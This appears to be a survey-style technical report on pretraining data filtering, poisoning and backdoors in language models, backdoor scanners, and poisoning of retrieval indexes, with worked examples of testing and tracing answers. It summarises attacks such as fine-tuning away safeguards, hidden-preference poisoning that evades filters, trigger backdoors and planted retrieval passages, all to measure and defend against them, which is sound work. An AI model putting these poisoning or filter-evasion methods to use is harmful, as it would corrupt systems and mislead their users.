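Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered pretraining data, then trained them on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning the filtered knowledge. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore that knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's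 internal activity on dangerous subjects.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder to obtain, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 by its developers' estimate.

The protection from filtering disappeared when the missing facts were in the context. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each one. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Circuit breaking prevented models from answering well, but no defence held when a model was trained further and also given the abstract. Filtering the training corpus therefore gives no protection against hazardous text in a retrieval index. A provider can also make use of this by filtering the training corpus and giving only trusted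 users access to a database of sensitive papers.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect this is because models learn a technical fact from a small set of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. Filtering can still change tendencies, since removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in experiments by Tice and colleagues.

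### Filtering single tokens

A document can contain one dangerous paragraph among many useful ones, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove a model's medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving its knowledge of biology. They either left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

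The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered ones. For the largest model, removing tokens had the same effect as cutting computing by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The factor grew with model size. The token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. The exam results are a fairer test because the factor is based on prediction error, which the method acts on directly.

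Filtering a subject out of the training data does not necessarily stop a model from learning to refuse questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's tests on medicine, the filtered models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one. The researchers also found that an inaccurate classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove more text. Their models were small, however, and medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary. A false refund rule uses the same words as a correct one, so a classifier that recognises the subject would remove both.

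### Filters designed for poison

Some filters look for signs of poisoning rather than a particular subject. Perplexity filters rely on the common assumption that poisoned text looks odd and therefore has high perplexity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on three poisoned fine-tuning datasets, using GPT-2 to compute perplexity. When set to remove at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two.

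The poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones. A second filter, based on how badly a partly trained model predicted the answers, also wrongly scored the poisoned examples lower. In two datasets, every poisoned example scored below every clean one, so removing the lowest-scoring examples would have worked perfectly. But a developer who doesn't know the attack can't know whether to remove the highest or the lowest scores.

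*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge could find poisoned examples that resembled ordinary questions and answers on the dataset's subject. Most configurations found none of them.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images, and reports much better results. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. If it worked equally well on a web corpus of 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 246 poisoned documents and about 10.8 million clean ones. Only about one in every 44,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

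A developer could discard everything the filter flags, even though the filter would be useless for choosing documents for people to read. Discarding them would remove 5.4% of the corpus, less than the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removes, and leave about four poisoned documents. It is harder to know whether a filter stays accurate against attacks its designers did not test.

### Poison that no reader recognises

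Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a dataset to defeat such filters. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a second model rated as favourable to it. The remaining answers were things like a temperature conversion or a definition of an API. Models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target, even models from a different family than the one that wrote them. With Ronald Reagan as the target, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers to "name your favourite" questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 74% and Gemma-4-12B-it in 6%. The rate was 0% for all three models after training on clean data.

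The researchers tried 11 defences on the dataset, and none consistently stopped the attack. One used a language model that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. Another had a model paraphrase every answer. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell whether an answer was clean or written for one of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The weaker filters stopped older attacks, so poor design alone doesn't explain why they failed here.

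In most experiments, all the training examples came from the poisoned model. The effect depended on the share of examples from that model, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant. The dependence on share suggests that mixing in enough data from other sources would weaken this attack. Homeopathic learning is an exception, and a filter that scores examples one at a time cannot detect it.

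A reader who knew what to look for would find the statements that Hu and colleagues planted, but the documents look ordinary, and when the trigger is a file path, there is no rare string to search for.

### Searching for benchmark questions

Developers also search the corpus for questions from the benchmarks they plan to use, because a model that has trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. They usually look for long runs of words shared by a benchmark question and a document. The suffix array behind OLMoTrace makes this search fast, but the search misses reworded or translated questions.

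A suspiciously high benchmark score can come from clues in the answer options rather than from leaked questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models only the answer options from WMDP-Bio, without the questions, and the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. Always picking the longest option scored 46%. Llama 3.3 scored highest, at 54.7%, although its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out, so the options themselves must give many answers away. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, almost a third of the test.

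*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* points out that data advertised as improving benchmark scores can be poisoned. A search for copied benchmark questions would not find a backdoor in newly written practice questions.

### Why reading a random sample misses rare poison

After the automatic checks, people usually read a sample of what is left. If *k* of *N* documents are poisoned and someone reads *n* of them at random, the chance of coming across at least one is

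1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

For 250 poisoned documents among 200 million, the results are:

| Documents read | Chance that the sample contains a poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 11.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 71.3% |
| 2,400,000 | 95.0% |

Reading 2.4 million documents at one minute each would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. This estimate also assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned document. Readers who recognise only half of them would need to read twice as many documents, and no amount of reading would be enough for the temperature conversions in *Phantom Transfer*.

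Finding no poison in a sample is also weak evidence that the corpus has none. If 10,000 randomly chosen documents contain no poison, the developer can be 95% confident only that the poisoned share of the corpus is below about 0.03%. In a corpus of 200 million documents, that could still mean up to about 60,000 poisoned ones.

Sampling works well for common faults. A sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including one with an error that affects 1% of the corpus, such as broken text extraction. Sampling each source separately also helps. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website with 100,000 pages, reading about 1,200 of its pages would give a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling by source would not work for poisoned comments spread over 190,000 websites.

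### Training two small models

If one source looks suspicious, the developer can measure its effect directly by training two small models, one with the source and one without. Both should train on the same number of tokens, because otherwise the result partly reflects a difference in the amount of data. O'Brien and colleagues kept the amounts equal by training the filtered models on a little of their data more than once. In mid-training, they also added biology text that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar.

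Each of their training runs took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 graphics processors. Training a smaller model takes far less computing time, but the result may not hold for a large one. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing. Before post-training, the shift in preference was roughly the same at every size. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the 709-million-weight model kept less than 15%. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models instead kept more of the poison's effect. Testing only a small model can therefore lead to overestimating the danger of one kind of poison and underestimating that of another.

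The comparison also works only if the tests bring out the behaviour, so a test for a backdoor must include the trigger. The developer should mix the suspect source with the data it will join in the real run, because the poison may need clean data to take effect. Small runs take little compute, so they can be repeated with several random seeds.

### Scanning the trained model

Some poisoned data will get through the checks, so the trained model needs testing too. The main difficulty is that the tester knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off.

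*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for backdoor triggers a model has memorised. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 settings for choosing tokens. Models with a backdoor often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and puts each one before ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to change the answer, make it more predictable and draw the model's attention away from the question. The scanner then tests whether the ten best candidates cause a large change in behaviour.

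The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that make a model repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors that make a model write insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often work too. It missed a backdoor when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Suppose someone scans a large public collection in which one model in a thousand has a backdoor. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, and the detection rate for fixed sentences, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it finds.

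Bullwinkel and colleagues used fine-tuning to add all their own backdoors, so the results may not apply to poison from pretraining. The model sees that poison among billions of other tokens and may not memorise it as well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and should be only one of several defences.

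*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how easily a false alarm rate can mislead. Its method checks how fine-tuning changed a model's weights for traces of a trigger, and flags the model if its score exceeds the highest score in a set of clean models. In a test on six clean models with different training settings, the method flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 models with a backdoor. For one model family, however, the threshold was set using a single clean model.

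### Triggers that depend on meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for such triggers by comparing a suspect model with a clean one. The researchers trained the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the prompts where the two models differ most.

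One test model had learned to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts with this trigger, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for similar prompts that should not activate the backdoor. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the US government and a policy question, the figures were only 7.0 and 3.7. Someone has to interpret the ranking the method produces, and the method works only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such prompts by hand. They also looked for memorised training data in one of their own models, as the Microsoft scanner does, and found only weak signs of it.

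Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that causes it. Their methods succeeded on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Draganov and colleagues also audited the models trained on their poisoned answers. They asked the models directly about their preferences, had them complete sentences about their loyalties, and had another AI question them at length. These audits sometimes revealed the attack that all 11 data filters had failed to stop, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password.

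## When does a retrieved passage change the answer?

A model whose training data passed every check can still give a wrong answer because of a passage in its retrieval index. For this to happen, the search has to return the passage for the user's question, and the model has to base its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The paper derives them for attacks, but they also apply to an outdated help page.

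### Multiplying the two conditions

Let *r* be the share of questions for which the search returns the passage. Let *f* be the share of replies that give the passage's answer when it is in the context, and *b* the share that would give the same answer to the same questions without it. If the search doesn't return the passage, the context is the same as if the passage did not exist, so those questions add nothing to the effect. Over all questions, the counterfactual effect is therefore

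Δ = *r* (*f* − *b*).

Suppose the shop's index contains the current policy of 30 days and an outdated help page that allows refunds for 90 days. The search passes the three highest-scoring passages to the model. Two customers ask the same thing in different words, with these cosine similarities:

| Passage | "Can I get a refund after 60 days?" | "My parcel came two months ago. Can I send it back?" |
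|---|---|---|
| Outdated help page (90 days) | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Current policy (30 days) | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Exchanges for another size | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Return labels | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Lost parcels | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The outdated page ranks first for the first wording and last for the second. If 70% of customers use wording like the first, *r* is 0.70. If the assistant grants the refund in 60% of replies when the outdated page is in its context and 5% when it isn't, the effect is 0.70 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.385, or about 39 extra wrong refunds per 100 questions. A tester who tried only the second wording would miss this fault.

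The formula is exact, but the value of *f* for a given passage depends on what else the search returns, so a tester has to measure it with the passages retrieved for real questions.

### Wording, rank and the number of passages

Real similarity scores can be as low as those in the example. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared medical questions with the five nearest passages from a textbook collection. With Contriever, a general-purpose embedding model, the average angle between question and passage was about 71°, a cosine of 0.33. With MedCPT, a biomedical model, it was between 41° and 53°, a cosine of roughly 0.75 to 0.60.

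A document that contains the question itself usually beats such passages, even if most of its text is about something else. Xian and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to a question moves its embedding *q* by some amount *v* that is nearly perpendicular to *q*. The inner product with the question then hardly changes:

*q* · (*q* + *v*) = ‖*q*‖² + *q* · *v* ≈ ‖*q*‖².

Cosine similarity does fall, because the combined vector is longer. If *v* is as long as *q*, the cosine is 0.71. With Contriever, that is about twice the cosine for the textbook passages. With MedCPT, such a document would rank first by inner product but not reliably by cosine, because many textbook passages have a cosine of at least 0.71. An outdated FAQ written with no intent to mislead can also outrank the current policy, because it repeats customers' questions almost word for word while the policy uses legal terms.

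Passing more passages to the model makes it more likely that a low-ranked one is included. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a retrieval system with planted false passages. Raising the number of passages from two to five increased the share of questions for which a planted one was retrieved by about 9 percentage points. The search method had a larger effect. Compared with BM25, which matches words, a search that follows links between related documents returned planted passages 17 points less often, and an embedding search 4 points less often. However, the planted passages repeated key words from the questions, which makes BM25 more likely to return them, so the order of the three methods may be different for other faults.

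Adding passages can also make the model less likely to adopt a wrong one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave GPT-4o a document with a wrong value for questions it could answer correctly without help. It adopted the wrong value in 58% of cases when this was the only document, and in 38% when they added four related ones. The wrong document was always in the context, so the added documents could only reduce its influence. In the shop, passing on five passages instead of three would bring the outdated page into every conversation, so the total effect would fall only if the two extra passages lowered *f* from 0.60 to below about 0.44.

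### When the model follows a passage

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a common division of knowledge conflicts into three kinds: between the context and what the model learned in training, between passages in the context, and within the model's own knowledge. Most experiments study the first kind.

*ClashEval* was an early systematic test of whether a retrieved document changes a model's answer, with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it in about 90% of cases, so a model can resist false documents without ignoring correct ones.

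Two things made a model less likely to follow the document. One was confidence. Wu and colleagues measured it by the probability the model gave to its own answer without the document. For each rise of 10 percentage points in this probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The other was an implausible value. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg by itself. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. (The correct dose was 30 mg.)

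A shop's refund period is more like the news questions than the drug doses. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97% with a correct one. A model has usually learned nothing definite about one shop's policy, and both 30 and 90 days are plausible, so a wrong passage is likely to change its answer.

Newer models still follow false documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting the most plausible wrong option. In the multiple-choice test, most answers followed the document, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. The models resisted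 false claims much better on FaithEval, an older benchmark where those claims are more obvious. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often.

A model may detect a conflict without telling the user. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in their explanations to the user. On realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the share of responses that flagged the false claim fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible. The tested models themselves rated plausibility, so experts might rank the documents differently. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who relies on the model to catch errors, because users are also likely to miss plausible ones.

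### Authority and repetition

To measure the effect of a source's apparent authority, researchers have to keep it separate from what the model already knows. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this with invented people, places and organisations. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and measured how naming the sources changed the probability of choosing table A:

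*P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named).

They ran each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer because of its position. Eleven of the 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference, even though repetition adds no evidence.

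Formal formatting has a less consistent effect. Luo and colleagues presented the same false claims as casual posts, encyclopedia entries or scientific articles. Claude Sonnet 5 was less likely to carry out the task as the format became more formal, possibly because the more formal documents were longer and contained more invented detail that could prompt an objection. The other models mostly carried out the task in every format.

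### Outdated, retracted and duplicate documents

An index can contain false passages even if nobody has attacked it. *ClashEval* notes that in 2024 Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken web pages.

Outdated policies are especially hard for similarity search to handle. If a shop changes "90 days" to "30 days" and leaves the rest of the page alone, the old and new versions have almost the same embedding. Most questions that retrieve one will also retrieve the other, often with nearly equal scores. These scores don't indicate which version is in force. Unless the passage includes a date or the operator removes the old page, the model has to choose between two official-looking statements from the same source.

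Retracted research papers cause a similar problem. A journal typically publishes the retraction as a separate notice, and an index built from older copies of the abstracts may not include it. A search then returns the paper as easily as before, and its text is just as formal and plausible. Training may have taught the model about a well-known retraction, but not about one issued after the training data was collected. None of the conflict experiments above used real retracted papers, but their results suggest that a model would rarely object to a paper whose error only a specialist would notice.

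Near-duplicates can affect both conditions. If three copies of the outdated help page score 0.44, 0.44 and 0.43, they fill all three places and exclude the current policy, which scores 0.41, so the model receives no conflicting passage. If there is room for the current policy as well, the repetition can still make the model more likely to answer 90 days. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, repetition shifted answers towards less credible sources in the same way.

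Sometimes the passages do not settle the question, and the right reply is to say so. Schuster and colleagues also gave their models the option "Can't be answered" when two tables with no named source contradicted each other. Llama 3.1 8B gave this option an average probability of 1.5%, and OLMo 2 32B gave it 0.2%. The most cautious model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it 59.4%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. These are older open models, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants, but an operator can run the same test with two contradictory policy pages.

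Retrieval can also make a model less safe even when the documents are accurate and harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* and found that a safe model combined with safe documents can still produce unsafe answers. Checking the model and the documents separately would miss this, so safety tests have to include the model with its index attached.

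### Planted passages

In the main experiment of *PoisonedRAG*, a 2025 security conference paper, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions per dataset and a false answer to each. They added five planted texts per question to collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. Even when they had no access to the search model, the replies contained the false answer for 88% to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset and on which of eight models wrote the answers. The models included GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier.

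Their comparison of different planted texts shows why both conditions matter. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with PaLM 2 as the model:

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% |

Passages containing only the question were always retrieved, but they gave the model no false answer to repeat. Passages containing only the false account often changed the model's answer, but they made up only about half of the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the false account alone made up 99% of the retrieved passages and the attack succeeded every time, so an attacker does not always need to match the wording of the question.

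The conditions strongly favoured the attack. The researchers planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received hardly any correct text. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more passages than the researchers had planted. An attacker also has to guess in advance what people will ask.

Xian and colleagues (ICML 2025) examined this guess more closely in medical question answering. They tested 225 combinations of three document collections, three embedding models, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information. They counted a planted document as a success if it was among the top two results for its question. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. The rate was still about 80% in most cases when GPT-4 reworded the questions, so an attacker needs to know only roughly what a doctor will ask.

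These are retrieval rates, the *r* in the formula. Much of the planted information, such as invented personal details, had little to do with the question, and the experiment did not measure whether a model would use it in an answer. *PoisonedRAG* found a 3% success rate for planted questions, which shows that a passage can come first in every search and have almost no effect on the answer.

### When planted passages fail

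Adding more passages with the correct answer was the most effective obstacle to poisoning in later tests. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on the original datasets and on versions expanded with such passages.

| | Natural Questions | With more correct passages | HotpotQA | With more correct passages |
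|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score for planted texts (highest is 1) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Attack success rate | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 27% | 65% | 13% | 64% |

The retrieval score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted and the share of planted passages that were retrieved, fell by half. If nothing else had changed, the attacks' success rates should also have fallen by about half, to roughly 31% and 40%. They fell much further, so the correct passages must also have made the model less likely to follow the planted ones that remained. Attacks that plant texts to make a system refuse to answer depended even more on correct passages being scarce. The success rate of one such attack on Natural Questions dropped from 85% to 3%.

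Adding correct passages gives only partial protection against poisoning. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced attacks that plant only one text per question. In its tests, adding correct passages reduced one version's success rate from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions and from 99% to 47% on HotpotQA. Single-text attacks are also harder to notice because there are no near-identical copies to find.

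Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often in conversations with several turns and in systems that decide for each question whether to search. When a system of the latter kind answers a question from the model's weights, a planted passage has no effect.

The choice of model also matters. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, the success rate was 17 percentage points higher with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, which more often declined to answer. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that stronger and newer models may resist passages that merely assert a false answer, because these models check the passages against what they learned in training. This would help with well-known facts but not with a refund period, because the model has nothing to check it against.

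### The Pravda dispute

Researchers can't control the index behind a live assistant, which makes results harder to explain. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*, 48.2% of the answers identified the claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. The network had some 150 domains and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

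Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, came to a different conclusion. In April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, each in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim. The citations were unevenly distributed:

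| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five on very specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that if grooming had worked broadly, Pravda sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

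The 33% and 5% rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different prompts and chatbots, so the gap does not show that one study measured correctly and the other did not. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules. They also say that NewsGuard mixed repeated claims with claims that a chatbot had flagged as false, although the breakdown in The Decoder lists debunking answers separately. Their own sample was small and came from a single day.

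The explanations are also largely compatible. A data void affects both conditions. When there are few competing pages, a false one ranks higher, and the model has neither correct passages nor firm knowledge to set against it. Flooding the web with articles will therefore work best where there are data voids. Riddle, in an article on the dispute, also considers the findings compatible. Intent remains in dispute. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media cover the subject, which does not look like a campaign aimed at data voids.

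Neither result establishes whether the claims came from training or search. NewsGuard blames both search results and the crawlers that collect web pages. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, which can combine the model's knowledge with a live search. When an answer cites a Pravda page, we know that the search returned the page, but not that the answer depended on it. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 answers that supported false claims had some other basis, such as the model's weights, another website or invention by the model. Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations, but Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, which a simple search explanation does not predict.

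A developer could check whether a claim came from search or training by asking the same model the same questions with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from search, and if it remains, the model either learned it in training or made it up. Claims first published after the training data ends would be a cleaner test, since the model cannot have learned them in training. Blocking the Pravda sites and repeating the search would measure the effect of those sites, but a small effect would not mean that the claims are harmless. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network mostly republishes state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a search could find the same claims elsewhere.

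## How is a retrieval index tested, and a wrong answer traced to a passage?

The operator of a retrieval index can log the passages retrieved for every answer and rerun any question, whereas someone studying a live chatbot from outside can only guess which pages its search returned. The operator can therefore test the search and the answer separately, which is useful because search faults and answer faults need different repairs.

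### Testing the search and the answer

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I get a refund after 60 days, and who pays the postage?" A tester has marked two passages as necessary: the current policy (30 days) and the page on return labels (the customer pays). The search returns the outdated help page (90 days), the page on return labels and the page on exchanges, in that order.

Recall is the share of the necessary passages that the search returned, which is 1/2 here. Reciprocal rank, a common measure of ranking, is 1 divided by the position of the first necessary passage. That passage came second, so the reciprocal rank is also 1/2. The tester averages each measure over a fixed set of questions.

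The second test splits the answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved passages support each one:

| Claim in the answer | Does a retrieved passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds are available for 90 days | Yes, the outdated page | No |
| The customer pays the postage | Yes, the page on return labels | Yes |
| The money arrives within five days | No | Yes |

The first claim is supported by its passage but false, which calls for a repair to the index. The second is both supported and true. The third is true but unsupported, which calls for a change to the model or its instructions. Support measures whether the model kept to its passages, so a fully supported answer can still be wrong. *C²-Cite* (2026), a work on generating citations, also reports citation quality and answer correctness as separate scores.

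Marking the necessary passages takes expert time. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) uses a benchmark of 1,116 questions with reference citations from the European Court of Human Rights. Testers also have to mark every copy of a fact. If a list of common questions repeats the 30-day rule but the tester marked only the policy page, a search that returns the list gets no credit, even though the model received the rule.

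### When answers change and the documents do not

A newer embedding model gives every passage a different embedding, so the operator has to rebuild the index, and the order of the results can change. If the system gives the language model only the top three passages and the current policy drops from third to fourth place, the language model no longer receives it. Changing the passage length can put a rule and its exception in separate passages. Passing on five passages instead of three can bring in an outdated page that previously ranked too low.

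A regression test can catch such changes. Before the change, the operator runs a fixed set of questions and stores each answer, along with the retrieved passages and their order. The operator then reruns the questions after the change. If an answer is new and the passages are different, the search is the likely cause; if the passages are the same, the cause is the model, its instructions or chance.

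Average accuracy can hide how many answers changed. If accuracy on 200 questions falls from 90% to 87%, ten answers may have become wrong and four right, so 14 customers out of 200 would notice a difference. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The operator should therefore also run the old configuration twice to see how many answers change by chance.

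An operator can test the whole path from document to answer by planting a test document. For example, a page added to a copy of the index could describe an invented kettle with a 417-day warranty. The model can't have learned this figure in training, so an answer of 417 shows that the page got through splitting, search and generation. Adding a second version with a later date and a different figure would test which version the assistant follows. If the assistant still answers 417 after the operator deletes the page, a copy of the page remains somewhere.

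### Tracing an answer by hiding parts of the context

When a customer reports a wrong answer, the log lists the passages the model received but not which of them it used. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the passages that caused a statement, which may differ from those that support it. For example, if the assistant misreads a 90-day rule for exchanges as a rule for refunds, the passage about exchanges caused the answer even though no passage supports it.

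ContextCite splits the context into *m* sources, usually sentences, and hides a random subset of them. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if source *i* stays in and 0 if not, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability that the model would write its original answer from what is left. The method converts this probability to log-odds,

*g*(*v*) = log( *f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*)) ),

and repeats the measurement for many random subsets. It then fits a linear model,

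*ĝ*(*v*) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ,

by choosing *b* and the weights to minimise

Σ (*g*(*v*) − *ĝ*(*v*))² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|,

where the first sum runs over the subsets. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of source *i*. The second term, known as the Lasso penalty, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The approach is the same as that of datamodels for training data, but each measurement takes one pass through the model instead of a training run. The model doesn't even have to write a new answer, since one pass is enough to score the existing one.

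Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. With 32 extra passes, it matched or beat every alternative, including removing one source at a time, and results could improve with 64 to 256 passes. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would take 98 passes. When they planted an instruction that took over the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

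Attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, take less computation to obtain. They did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama but poorly for Phi-3. *AttnTrace* (2025) builds a more elaborate tracing method on them and reports better results than earlier ones.

Hiding random subsets also helps with duplicates. Suppose the wrong answer has log-odds of +3 (a probability of 95%) when the model has the complete 90-day rule and −3 (5%) when it doesn't. If all four combinations of two passages are equally common and there is no penalty, each passage gets a weight of 3, whether the two are copies or halves of the rule:

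| Left in the context | Copies: measured | Copies: linear model | Halves: measured | Halves: linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages | +3 | +4.5 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Only one | +3 | +1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
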